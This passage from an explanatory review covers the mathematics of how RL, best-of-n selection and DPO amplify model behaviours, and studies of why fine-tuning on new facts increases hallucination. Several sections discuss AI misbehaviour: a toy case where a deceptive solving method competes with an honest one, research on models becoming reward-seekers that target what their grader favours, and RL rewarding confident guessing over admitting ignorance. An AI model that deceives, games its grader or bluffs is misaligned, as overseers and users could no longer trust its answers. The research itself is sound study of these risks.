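where Z is the constant that makes the total come to one. The new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(r/β).

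Now suppose that every answer with some trait scores Δ more than every answer without it. Adding up the probabilities in each group and dividing one total by the other, Z cancels and the odds of the trait rise by a factor of exp(Δ/β):

$$\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{\Delta}{\beta}$$

A trait that starts at 1% has odds of 1 to 99. An advantage of 3β multiplies those odds by about 20, to roughly 0.203, which is a rate of 16.9%.

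| Starting rate | Advantage of β | Advantage of 3β | Advantage of 5β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 12.9% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 16.9% | 60.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% | 69.1% | 94.3% |
| 50% | 73.1% | 95.3% | 99.3% |

Nothing in the formula returns the rate to its level in the data. If the developer halves β and keeps the rewards the same, the 16.9% in the table becomes about 80%. A small, steady bias in a reward model can therefore produce a large change in behaviour when the penalty is weak.

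The formula applies to each request separately, so a developer who puts an average starting rate into it may get the wrong forecast. Suppose the 1% trait occurs in 20% of the answers to one request in twenty, and never elsewhere. An advantage of 3β raises it to 83% on those requests and leaves it at zero on the others, so the overall rate ends at 4.2%, not the 16.9% that the formula gives for a 1% starting rate.

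Scores within each group also vary in practice, and the exact shift depends on more than the averages:

$$\log\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{trait}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{no trait}]}$$

If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the logarithm of each of these two expectations is μ/β + s²/2β². A trait can therefore become more common without raising the average score, if it makes scores more variable. For example, if bold and cautious answers have equal mean scores but standard deviations of 1.5β and β, the share of bold answers rises from 1% to about 1.9%. This happens because the optimiser raises the probability of bold answers that happened to score well by more than it lowers the probability of those that scored badly.

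The derivation assumes that the reward stays fixed, the optimiser reaches the optimum and the model can adjust each answer separately. Real training runs stop before the optimum, and some recipes leave out the penalty. An answer that the starting model never gives also keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

### Picking the best of several answers

A developer can shift a model's outputs without any RL by drawing n answers to a request, scoring them and keeping the best. If the scorer always prefers answers with a trait, the chosen answer has it whenever at least one of the n does:

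$$1-(1-p_0)^n$$

If a trait appears in 1% of samples and the scorer always favours it, best-of-16 sampling raises its frequency to 14.9%, about what an advantage of 2.85β would produce under the KL penalty. Best-of-16 can never make a trait more than 16 times as common, however strongly the scorer favours it, while the trait's frequency under the KL optimum keeps rising with the size of the advantage. Drawing more samples raises the best-of-n limit, and with 64 samples the same trait reaches 47%.

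Few scorers are so consistent. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread for answers with and without the trait, but average one standard deviation higher for those with it, best-of-16 raises the share of answers with the trait from 1% to about 4%. This assumes that the samples are independent and that the trait is equally likely for every request.

Selecting answers does not by itself change the model. But if the developer fine-tunes the model on the selected answers, the higher rate among them becomes the rate in the training data, and even a model that imitates the data perfectly will reproduce it.

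### Predicting a behaviour's course during RL

The optimum gives an end point but no timetable. For the path, researchers have borrowed the replicator equation, which biologists developed to describe how gene variants spread through a population. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) writes it in a form that suits learning as well as inheritance:

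$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln x_i = f_i - \bar f$$

Here x_i is the share of strategy i, f_i its fitness and f̄ the average fitness of the population. In RL the strategies are kinds of answer and fitness is reward. The difference in log-probability between two strategies changes at a rate equal to their difference in fitness, so log-odds are the natural scale for the process. If rewards stay constant, the shares after time t are proportional to the starting shares times exp(t f_i). This is the KL optimum with β replaced by 1/t, so in this idealised setting a longer run has the same effect as a weaker penalty.

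*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a flow of this type for GRPO when the program that checks answers makes mistakes, to determine whether the mistakes only slow learning or can reverse it. For example, a checker that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones still gives correct answers an advantage, so wrong answers die out, though more slowly than under a perfect checker. If it passes 60% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, perhaps because the wrong ones sound more confident, wrong answers have the advantage and take over.

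Reflection AI, an American developer, applied the idea to a full-scale model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, an open-weight model with about 501 billion parameters, and includes an equation for forecasting how common a behaviour will become during RL. GRPO's comparisons within a group of answers are in units of the group's standard deviation. Let p be the share of answers with the behaviour, and suppose that they score g standard deviations above the alternatives. Relative to the group's average, the behaviour then has a mean advantage of g(1 − p), and the alternatives have −gp. Each side's log-weight moves in proportion to its share times its advantage, which comes to gp(1 − p) for the behaviour and −gp(1 − p) for the alternatives. Subtracting one from the other gives the change in the log-odds L:

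$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, p(1-p)$$

The constant κη describes how fast a model learns under a given training recipe. A behaviour becomes more common if its g is positive, becomes less common if g is negative, and stays about as common as it was after SFT if g is near zero.

The factor p(1 − p), which the standard replicator equation lacks, makes rare behaviours slow to start because they seldom appear in the optimiser's samples. A behaviour with constant g that rises from 1% to 50% spends nearly half that time getting from 1% to 2%. With the same g, a behaviour that starts at 10% reaches 50% in about an eighth of the time, so one that starts at 1% would need about eight times the selective advantage to reach 50% as soon. Under the standard equation, it would need only about twice the advantage. SFT therefore strongly affects which behaviours RL later amplifies, even when those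 behaviours are still uncommon after SFT.

To make a forecast, Reflection AI measured p and g before RL began, on a few dozen groups of scored answers. It fitted κη to one completed run and reused the value for others. A companion equation, for the reward itself, has average reward rising in proportion to the spread of rewards within a group:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \kappa\eta\,\sigma_R$$

Across 318 training runs, the gains this equation predicted for each component of the reward correlated with the actual gains at 0.79. A simpler predictor, the starting model's score when only the best of k attempts counts, correlated at 0.46.

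Those correlations are for rewards, not the rates of behaviours. For behaviours, Reflection AI tested only whether the equation could predict, from initial measurements, if a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. It predicted the direction correctly. The company then used such forecasts to design filters and reward changes that reduced habits such as template-heavy answers and needless formatting. This is good evidence, from an unusually large set of runs, that selective advantage matters, but it does not show that the equation can predict whether a misbehaviour's rate will end at 5% or 15%.

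The equation should fail when g changes during training. For example, a trick may get no reward while the model performs it clumsily, but a high reward later. Rare behaviours are also hard to forecast, because a few dozen groups may not contain them. In a sample of 640 answers, a behaviour with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 is more likely than not to be missing. In an extreme case, Reflection AI wanted Beam to decline questions it could not answer, but the model did this so rarely that the company had to teach it through SFT before RL could reinforce it.

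### How a trait spreads when nothing rewards it

Many traits have no place in the scoring rule. A program that checks sums ignores whether the working is polite or pompous. Even so, under the replicator equation the rate of any trait changes according to

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{trait}} - \bar r_{\text{no trait}}\big)$$

where the two averages are the mean rewards of answers with and without the trait. The right-hand side is the covariance between the trait and the reward. It makes no difference whether the trait caused the higher reward or merely came along with something that did.

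Suppose 10% of a model's answers to arithmetic questions are pompous. 80% of the pompous answers are correct, perhaps because the model learned that tone from textbooks, compared with 40% of the plain ones. The reward depends only on correctness. As training removes wrong answers, the pompous share rises to 8 of every 44 that remain, or 18%. If the model can adjust every answer separately, the share stops rising there, because plain and pompous correct answers receive the same reward. In that case, a trait can't grow beyond its share of the rewarded answers.

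Training a neural network on one answer can also change its other answers. A training step that makes one pompous, correct answer more likely may strengthen an internal feature that also produces pomposity in wrong answers and in answers about other subjects. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes a theoretical case that such features matter for alignment. The concern is that training may reinforce the features a model uses to simulate a persona, along with the answers they helped to produce. The post also points out that only answers the model tries can be rewarded. If every attempt at a hard problem comes from a ruthless persona, training has no kinder attempt to reinforce, even if one would have scored as well.

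When several traits earn the same reward, the most common one can also crowd out the others. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this "rich-get-richer dynamics" and uses a small mathematical model to study how the starting point of RL affects its result. The type of update in Beam's equation is enough to produce this effect. Suppose a model solves a task honestly 10% of the time and deceptively 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. Both methods earn the full reward.

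| | Honest | Deceptive | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10% | 1% | 89% |
| After RL, standard replicator equation | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1% |
| After RL, updates weighted by frequency | 98.6% | 0.4% | 1% |

Under the standard equation, the honest method stays ten times as common as the deceptive one, and both become nine times as common as they were at the start. When each method's update is also proportional to how often the model uses it, the honest method grows so much faster that the deceptive one ends below its starting rate, even though it earns full reward every time. If the starting rates were swapped, the deceptive method would end at 98.6%. Because both methods earn the same reward, the outcome depends on the model that RL starts from, which is why Geodesic focuses on the state of a model just before heavy RL.

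These calculations follow average updates, but a real run samples a limited number of answers, so chance can determine which trait becomes most common. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small chat model, Qwen3.5-2B, to maximise a score from 0 to 9 that it gave each of its own answers, without any criteria. The 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, with one of two wordings for the request to score. They ended in very different personas, including one that claimed human-like feelings, a Party loyalist and one that produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. Thirty runs shared each wording, so chance in the training must account for much of the variety. Zhong describes the work as mostly a toy project. Because the model scored itself, the source of the reward also changed during training, so the equations above,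 which hold rewards fixed, could not have predicted where a run would end.

Until recently, most arguments about which traits RL favours were qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying the training pressures that make traits more or less common. The researchers tested it across RL pipelines. They aim to identify which pressure is making a misaligned trait more common, so that developers can address the cause instead of the symptom. For example, a developer who sees deception rise would want to know whether the reward favours it directly or whether it spreads because it accompanies competent answers. Correcting the score for deception would remove the original cause only in the first case.

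The framework also predicts that, with the same amount of computing, training on more kinds of task should favour strategies that work across all of them. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and aims for that. In a simplified example, suppose a rule that suits only one kind of task starts out 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking, and both earn the same reward on that task. Suppose also that a full training run adds 10 to the log-weight of any strategy that earns reward throughout. If there is only one kind of task, both gain 10 and the special rule stays 1,000 times as common. If the developer divides the run equally among ten kinds of task, each special rule gains only 1, while reward-seeking still gains 10. The ratio of reward-seeking to each special rule then grows by a factor of e⁹, or about 8,100, so reward-seeking ends up about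 eight times as common as each rule.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gives a similar result. Reward-seeking can come to dominate from a lower starting probability when training is more diverse, and the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales. According to a comment on the post, the crucial assumption is that what a model learns about reward-seeking in one environment transfers to the others. Without transfer, reward-seeking gains no more in each environment than the local rule does. The comment also mentions another factor from the post, which is that some motivations may improve with practice faster than others. A model that reasons explicitly about its reward might do so badly at first and still overtake, because the reasoning leads it to try more effective answers.

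Experiments on whether RL produces reward-seeking disagree so far. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of one OpenAI model from different stages of an RL run and taught them that their grader favoured one behaviour and another authority favoured a different one. Later versions more often chose the behaviour the grader favoured. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL on automatically checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on one model, so it doesn't refute the theory, but that kind of RL evidently doesn't always produce the effect.

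### Pushing down rejected answers

DPO is derived from the same optimum as RL with a KL penalty. Rearranging the formula for π* gives the reward as r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] plus a constant, and DPO's loss uses that expression instead of a reward model's score. With unlimited preference data that covered every answer, both methods would lead to the same model. But real preference sets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers. The loss falls whenever the reward gap between a preferred and a rejected answer widens, even if both become less likely and the probability they lose moves to answers that nobody compared.

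Ren and Sutherland, in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2025), showed where it tends to go. A language model turns a list of raw scores, one for each option, into probabilities with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total. A training step of size η that lowers the log-probability of a rejected option changes the scores as follows:

$$\Delta z_{\text{rejected}} = -\eta\,(1-p_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\, p_i \;\text{ for every other option } i$$

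Every other option's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of them gains the most. Ren and Sutherland call the result the squeezing effect. The table shows one large step (η = 2) for four possible answers.

| Answer | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 87.4% | 48.0% |
| B | 20% | 9.2% | 37.3% |
| C | 9% | 3.3% | 13.5% |
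| D | 1% | 0.04% | 1.3% |

Lowering D's probability frees less than one percentage point, yet A gains more than 17. Most of that gain comes from B and C, which nobody had rejected. If A is a common falsehood or a stock evasion, training makes it much more frequent without presenting an example of it. If the rejected answer is instead A, the most likely one, the step works as a developer would hope and spreads A's lost probability over the other answers. The squeeze is therefore worst when a model's probabilities are already concentrated on a few answers and the rejected answer is one the model would almost never have given. Preference data collected from other models contains many such answers.

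Ren and Sutherland tracked the probabilities of several kinds of answer while training small open models with DPO. As training went on, preferred and rejected answers both became less likely, while the model's own most likely continuations gained probability. They found that running SFT on both the preferred and the rejected answers beforehand weakened this effect, because it made the rejected answers more probable when DPO started.

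The four-answer calculation leaves out the other half of DPO, the push that raises the preferred answer. If the model scored whole answers in a single list, that push would cancel the squeeze exactly, and only the scores of the preferred and rejected answers would change. In a language model, the cancellation holds only up to the first token where the two answers differ. After that, the model predicts each answer's next token from different preceding text, so pushing down the rejected answer squeezes probability towards the token the model already found most likely at each position in that answer. How far this spreads to text that users will see depends on how similarly the model processes that text and the rejected answer internally, which can't be worked out from the softmax formula alone.

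## Can training on true statements make a model state more falsehoods?

A training set with no false statements is the clearest test of amplification, because if the model states any falsehoods afterwards, its rate of falsehoods is higher than the data's. Both pretraining and fine-tuning on true statements can lead a model to state falsehoods. In pretraining, the model learns to make statements even about facts it has read too rarely to learn. In fine-tuning, learning new facts can make it give wrong answers to questions it used to get right.

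### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower bound on how often a base model makes errors, even if its training corpus contains none. The bound covers arbitrary facts, which no rule connects, such as birthdays. Knowing a million people's birthdays doesn't help a model predict another person's. The bound doesn't cover systematic facts, such as 572 being smaller than 120,523, because a model could learn the rule behind them from examples.

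The proof uses the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next item from a source will be one that hasn't appeared before. The estimate is the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements, each giving one person's birthday, and 20 million of them are about people mentioned only once. About 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people missing from the corpus. A model whose output resembles the source will also make about 20% of its statements about such people. It has no information about their birthdays, and only one of 365 possible dates is right for each person, so nearly all of those statements will be false.

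Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". Let sr, the singleton rate, be the number of questions that appear exactly once in the training data with a real answer, divided by the number of training examples N. Let E be the number of possible wrong answers to each question. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

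where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For the birthday corpus, the bound is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or 18.0% minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate here would be at most 20.1%, so no proof could raise the bound much. With the same singleton rate but only a million statements, the guarantee weakens to 7.7% minus δ.

To define δ, let A be the set of answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/E, which is 1/364 for birthdays. Then

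$$\delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$$

where p̂(A) is the chance that the model's own answer falls in A and p(A) is the chance that the source's answer does. Pretraining tends to make this gap small. Suppose someone multiplied the probability of every answer in A by a factor s and rescaled the total to one. For any one question, the average loss would change by

$$-p(A)\log s + \log\big(1 + (s-1)\,\hat p(A)\big)$$

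The slope of this expression at s = 1 is p̂(A) − p(A). If the average slope over all questions is not zero, some small change in s lowers the loss, and a large network should be able to learn such a simple adjustment.

A model can avoid errors by giving up calibration. Suppose it repeats the birthdays it has read and replies "I don't know" about everyone else. A then contains all of the model's answers but only 80% of the source's, so δ is 0.2 and the bound no longer implies any errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore call hallucination inevitable only for base models. Post-training can reduce it, although tests that give no credit for "I don't know" reward guessing.

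The bound also does not explain some familiar errors. Most books and articles appear many times in a large corpus, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent references. They suggest that limited capacity may be the cause.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on very simple models that choose each item based on the one before it, trained on sets of 10,000 facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once (the singleton rate) rose from zero to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about zero to about 50%. The bound allows hallucination to stay below the singleton rate because miscalibration rose too. Miao and Kearns then made models miscalibrated on purpose. Late in the fine-tuning of a small T5 model, they repeated 5% of the training biographies ten times each, which cut hallucination by about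 40%. In two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8% to 10%. The theory predicts the effect of singletons well, but not which kind of miscalibration will reduce hallucination.

The proof assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. In science, some untested statements are much more plausible than others. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) adapt the theory to that case. If each plausible candidate a model proposes has a 20% chance of being true, the model should make one discovery for every four falsehoods among them. When they fine-tuned models to propose chemical formulas or changes to DNA sequences, training sets with more singletons consistently led to more correct proposals. A developer who removes singletons to prevent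 fabrication may therefore lose some useful guesses.

### Learning new facts in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning often introduces facts that a model did not learn in pretraining. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured the effect of such facts by varying how many the fine-tuning data contained. They used Google's PaLM 2-S and short questions drawn from the public database Wikidata, such as "Where is Paris located?"

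To find out what the model already knew, the researchers asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers, and they sorted the questions by the results.

| Category | Most likely answer | Random samples | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Any result | 24% |
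| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Any result | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, always with the correct answers, and tested it on held-out questions. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on the held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had learned everything in the training set, and the unknown examples had clearly lowered its accuracy.

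A linear formula fitted the test accuracy, in per cent, across all the datasets and stages of training (R² = 0.86):

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here |D| is the size of the dataset, and the two counts are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. Learning unknown examples equal in number to a tenth of the dataset is associated with a drop of about 0.8 points.

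The damage was greatest when every training fact was unknown to the model. Accuracy on the whole test set fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes. On facts that the original model had reliably known, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. A model trained for as long on highly known facts still got 98.4% of those questions right, so long training alone does not explain the drop.

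As the model learned unknown facts, its accuracy also fell on seven kinds of question that were not in the training data, though less steeply (a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3). Learning where an obscure village is could apparently harm answers about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned a general behaviour of giving answers that its knowledge did not support.

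### Interference between similar names

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation against two others in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They reasoned that if the model copies the behaviour of answering regardless of what it knows, any unknown fact should do similar harm. If the model is running out of capacity, harm should grow with the number of new facts. If new facts interfere with old ones, harm should depend on how similarly the model represents the two.

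They first reproduced the effect by training Qwen 2.5, a small open model, on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it had reliably known peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When they trained it only on known facts, accuracy ended at 95.8%.

The main test used invented places, each assigned to a real country. In one version, the places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. In the other, they had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both versions. Learning a million of them lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points when the names were realistic. With identifiers, the drop was at most 4 points, regardless of the number of new facts.

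This is strong evidence against the capacity explanation, since the model stored a million identifiers with little harm. It also suggests that a general habit of answering without support isn't the main cause, because the identifiers trained the model to answer unknown questions just as much as the realistic names did.

Kaplan and colleagues then replaced one or two pieces of each realistic name with pieces of identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of each kind of name were to those of real cities.

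| Name of the invented place | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost after 10,000 new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simple model of memory explains the order. Suppose the network represents each place as a vector k and each possible answer as a vector u, and stores all its facts in one shared matrix. A training step of size η that teaches it "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the score of an answer y to the question about Milan by

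$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar u\rangle\;\langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\, k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle$$

Angle brackets denote the inner product, and ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. The first inner product does not depend on Milan. The second is large when the model represents the two places similarly, in which case training on Bergadena also raises the score of Greece for Milan. After enough such steps, the wrong country scores higher than Italy. The total effect grows with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with Milan. Kaplan and colleagues offer this as a qualitative account that predicts which names do more harm, but not how much. In the table, for example, the squared similarity is about 2.5 times as large for realistic names as for identifiers, but the loss of accuracy is five times as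 large.

They tested two remedies. One trains only part of the network. Each layer has an attention component, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward component, which processes each position separately. The other remedy, self-distillation, has three steps:

1. Train the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learns the format of the task.
2. Keep a frozen copy of it as a teacher.
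3. Continue training on all the facts, with an added penalty for departing from the teacher's predictions.

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student})$$

Kaplan and colleagues set λ to 1.

| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward components only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
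| Attention components only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Whole network with self-distillation | Over 93% | 91% |

Training only the attention components protected old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. This suits developers who want to teach only a format or a style. Self-distillation let the model learn new facts while keeping old ones. Penalizing changes to the network's parameters, rather than its predictions, worked much less well, leaving accuracy on old facts between 78% and 84%.

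Ordinary fine-tuning data contains fewer bare facts than the data in these experiments. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, standard fine-tuning left factual accuracy only 2.6 points below the starting model, though 7.4 points below the best level reached in any run. With self-distillation, accuracy ended 3.1 points above the starting model, and a judge preferred the answers slightly more often than those from standard fine-tuning. The 15-point loss in the first experiment is therefore a poor estimate of the loss a typical developer should expect.

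### Less attention to the name in the question

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, looked for a change in how the model processes the question. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and major. They first trained a small Qwen model on biographies of 2,000 of them, the "known" people. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the known people and kept the other half for testing. In each of four further runs, they replaced all the training questions about one attribute with questions about the 1,000 unknown people.

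| Attribute with unknown people | Accuracy, all training people known | Accuracy, unknown people for this attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% |
| Year of death | 65.0% | 32.2% |
| Major | 51.9% | 24.4% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% |

The test questions were all about known people, so the model was failing on facts it had learned earlier. Accuracy on the other three attributes fell much less, because the training data still contained known examples of them. In larger models, the relative loss on the affected attribute was even greater, at 81% with 8 billion parameters and 74% with 32 billion.

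The damage depended on the mix of known and unknown facts as well as the number of unknown ones. When Dang and colleagues replaced a small share of the facts about one attribute with unknown ones and kept the rest, accuracy declined slowly. When they removed the remaining known facts about that attribute, a small number of unknown facts did severe damage. A developer who measures only the overall share of unknown facts could therefore miss a small topic on which every fact is unknown.

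When a model generates a token, attention gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. Dang and colleagues measured the weight on the person's name as the model began its answer. This weight fell as the share of unknown facts rose, and accuracy fell with it. To test whether the change in attention caused errors, they added a penalty that kept the attention components' outputs close to their values before training. The penalty reduced the damage to performance on the affected attribute and on real-world questions. However, training on known facts normally strengthens attention to the name, and the penalty prevented that, so accuracy fell by 3.67% when they applied it to a model trained only on known facts.

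Their remedy, KnownPatch, adds known facts at the end of training. In the hardest test, the first 80% of the fine-tuning data was unknown facts and the last 20% was known facts. Accuracy was close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and slightly higher on real-world questions. Mixing the same examples in random order worked less well, and even adding only 5% known facts at the end beat the random order by a wide margin. The remedy also helped with attributes that the added facts did not cover, so it did more than remind the model of particular answers.

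Errors spread mainly between questions with similar wording. After Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts in one reasoning task, accuracy fell by 16.6% on tasks with similar words but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning in different words. This is compatible with the results of Kaplan and colleagues, because Dang and colleagues drew the names of known and unknown people from the same lists of first names and surnames, creating overlap that random identifiers avoid. Neither group has shown whether weaker attention to names causes the interference, results from it or adds to it.

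### Models tuned on science

The same concern applies to models fine-tuned on scientific publications to make them more reliable. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with the general models they came from. Its benchmark, SciFactCheck, has 2,500 prompts in five domains: engineering, life sciences, physical sciences and mathematics, social sciences, and arts and humanities. Each of 18 models wrote a paragraph of about 200 words on a concept and then listed references. The table gives median scores for the open models, nine general and seven scientific.

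| Measure | General | Scientific | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims supported by a survey paper | 0.667 | 0.632 | 0.15 |
| Claims supported by web search | 0.647 | 0.600 | 0.13 |
| Valid references | 0.182 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Assertive wording, from 1 to 6 | 4.837 | 4.869 | 0.15 |
| Average log-probability of a token | −0.125 | −0.154 | 0.36 |

On average, the scientific models did worse on all three measures of accuracy. They also worded claims more assertively while giving lower probabilities to their own text. Abu Ahmad and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning taught the style of scientific papers without the knowledge. But the differences are small, and there are exceptions. Only three of the seven scientific models were both more assertive and less confident than the model they were directly tuned from. OpenScholar, which can retrieve documents, had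 more claims supported by web search than its base model.

The measures of supported claims are also unreliable. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the web-based checker agreed with human experts at 0.27 and the survey-based one at 0.05. Two experts agreed with each other at only 0.30. Checking whether a reference exists is easier, and the automatic check was right about 90% of the time. The reference score was lower for all seven scientific models, so this is the study's firmest result. But a model's score can fall because it lists fewer valid references, even if it doesn't invent more.

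The study shows that training a model on a subject's literature doesn't guarantee that it will write more accurately about that subject. It can't show that new facts caused the decline, because the developers of these models used different methods and data, and because scientific corpora contain errors and outdated claims.

### Guessing or forgetting?

The controlled experiments show forgetting more clearly than a habit of guessing. Their main tests used facts the model had known and required an answer to every question, so they could detect the loss of an old answer but not a change from admitting ignorance to inventing an answer. Kaplan and colleagues' results with random identifiers therefore make a habit of guessing unlikely to be the main cause of errors on known facts, but do not show how much it contributes to errors on unknown ones.

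"Forgetting" may also be too strong a word. KnownPatch restored much of the model's accuracy on people not in the added examples, so the network must still have stored those facts, and fine-tuning had made it worse at retrieving them. Kaplan and colleagues also say that some of the errors they measured may come from poor recall of knowledge the model still has.

According to Dang and colleagues, a separate 2024 study by Katie Kang and others found that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions the way unfamiliar examples were answered in their training data. Gekhman and colleagues used this to reduce guessing by taking a training set in which half the facts were unknown and replacing the answers to those with "I don't know". The table converts their results to shares of all test questions.

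| Training answers for unknown facts | Length of training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | Early stop | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| True answers | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Early stop | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

The new labels removed more than half of the wrong answers, along with some correct ones, so the training examples affected whether the model guessed. The new labels also kept accuracy on the questions it answered at 61.8%, however long training lasted. Either explanation could account for this, because replacing the answers both taught the model to abstain and left it with no new facts to learn.

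## Does reinforcement learning reward confident guessing?

A model can avoid the lower bound on errors that applies to base models by saying "I don't know" when it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training often teaches models to guess instead, because most tests developers use give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A guess therefore scores the same as "I don't know" if it is wrong and higher if it is right.

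Take a model that is 30% sure of the year in which someone was born. If it guesses, it can expect 0.30 points, and if it declines, it gets none. Guessing would still pay if it were only 1% sure. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs λ points. The expected score for a guess becomes

$$0.30 - 0.70\,\lambda$$

which falls below zero once λ exceeds about 0.43. For any confidence p, answering beats declining when

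$$p - (1-p)\lambda > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

A tester who wants answers only above a confidence of t should therefore set the penalty at t/(1 − t).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for a guess at 30% | Confidence at which answering pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | Above 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | Above 20% |
| 1 | −0.40 | Above 50% |
| 3 | −1.80 | Above 75% |
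| 9 | −6.00 | Above 90% |

Partial credit for declining has the same effect as a penalty for wrong answers. Adding λ to every score and dividing by 1 + λ turns the scores 1 (correct), 0 (declined) and −λ (wrong) into 1, λ/(1 + λ) and 0, without changing the best choice. Half a point for "I don't know" is therefore equivalent to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They want the main benchmarks to state a penalty for wrong answers in their instructions, because a few extra hallucination tests would not outweigh the benchmarks that reward guessing. This part of their argument assumes that developers choose training recipes that do well on benchmarks. The assumption isn't needed for RL on automatically checkable problems, which commonly uses the binary right-or-wrong score itself as the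 reward.

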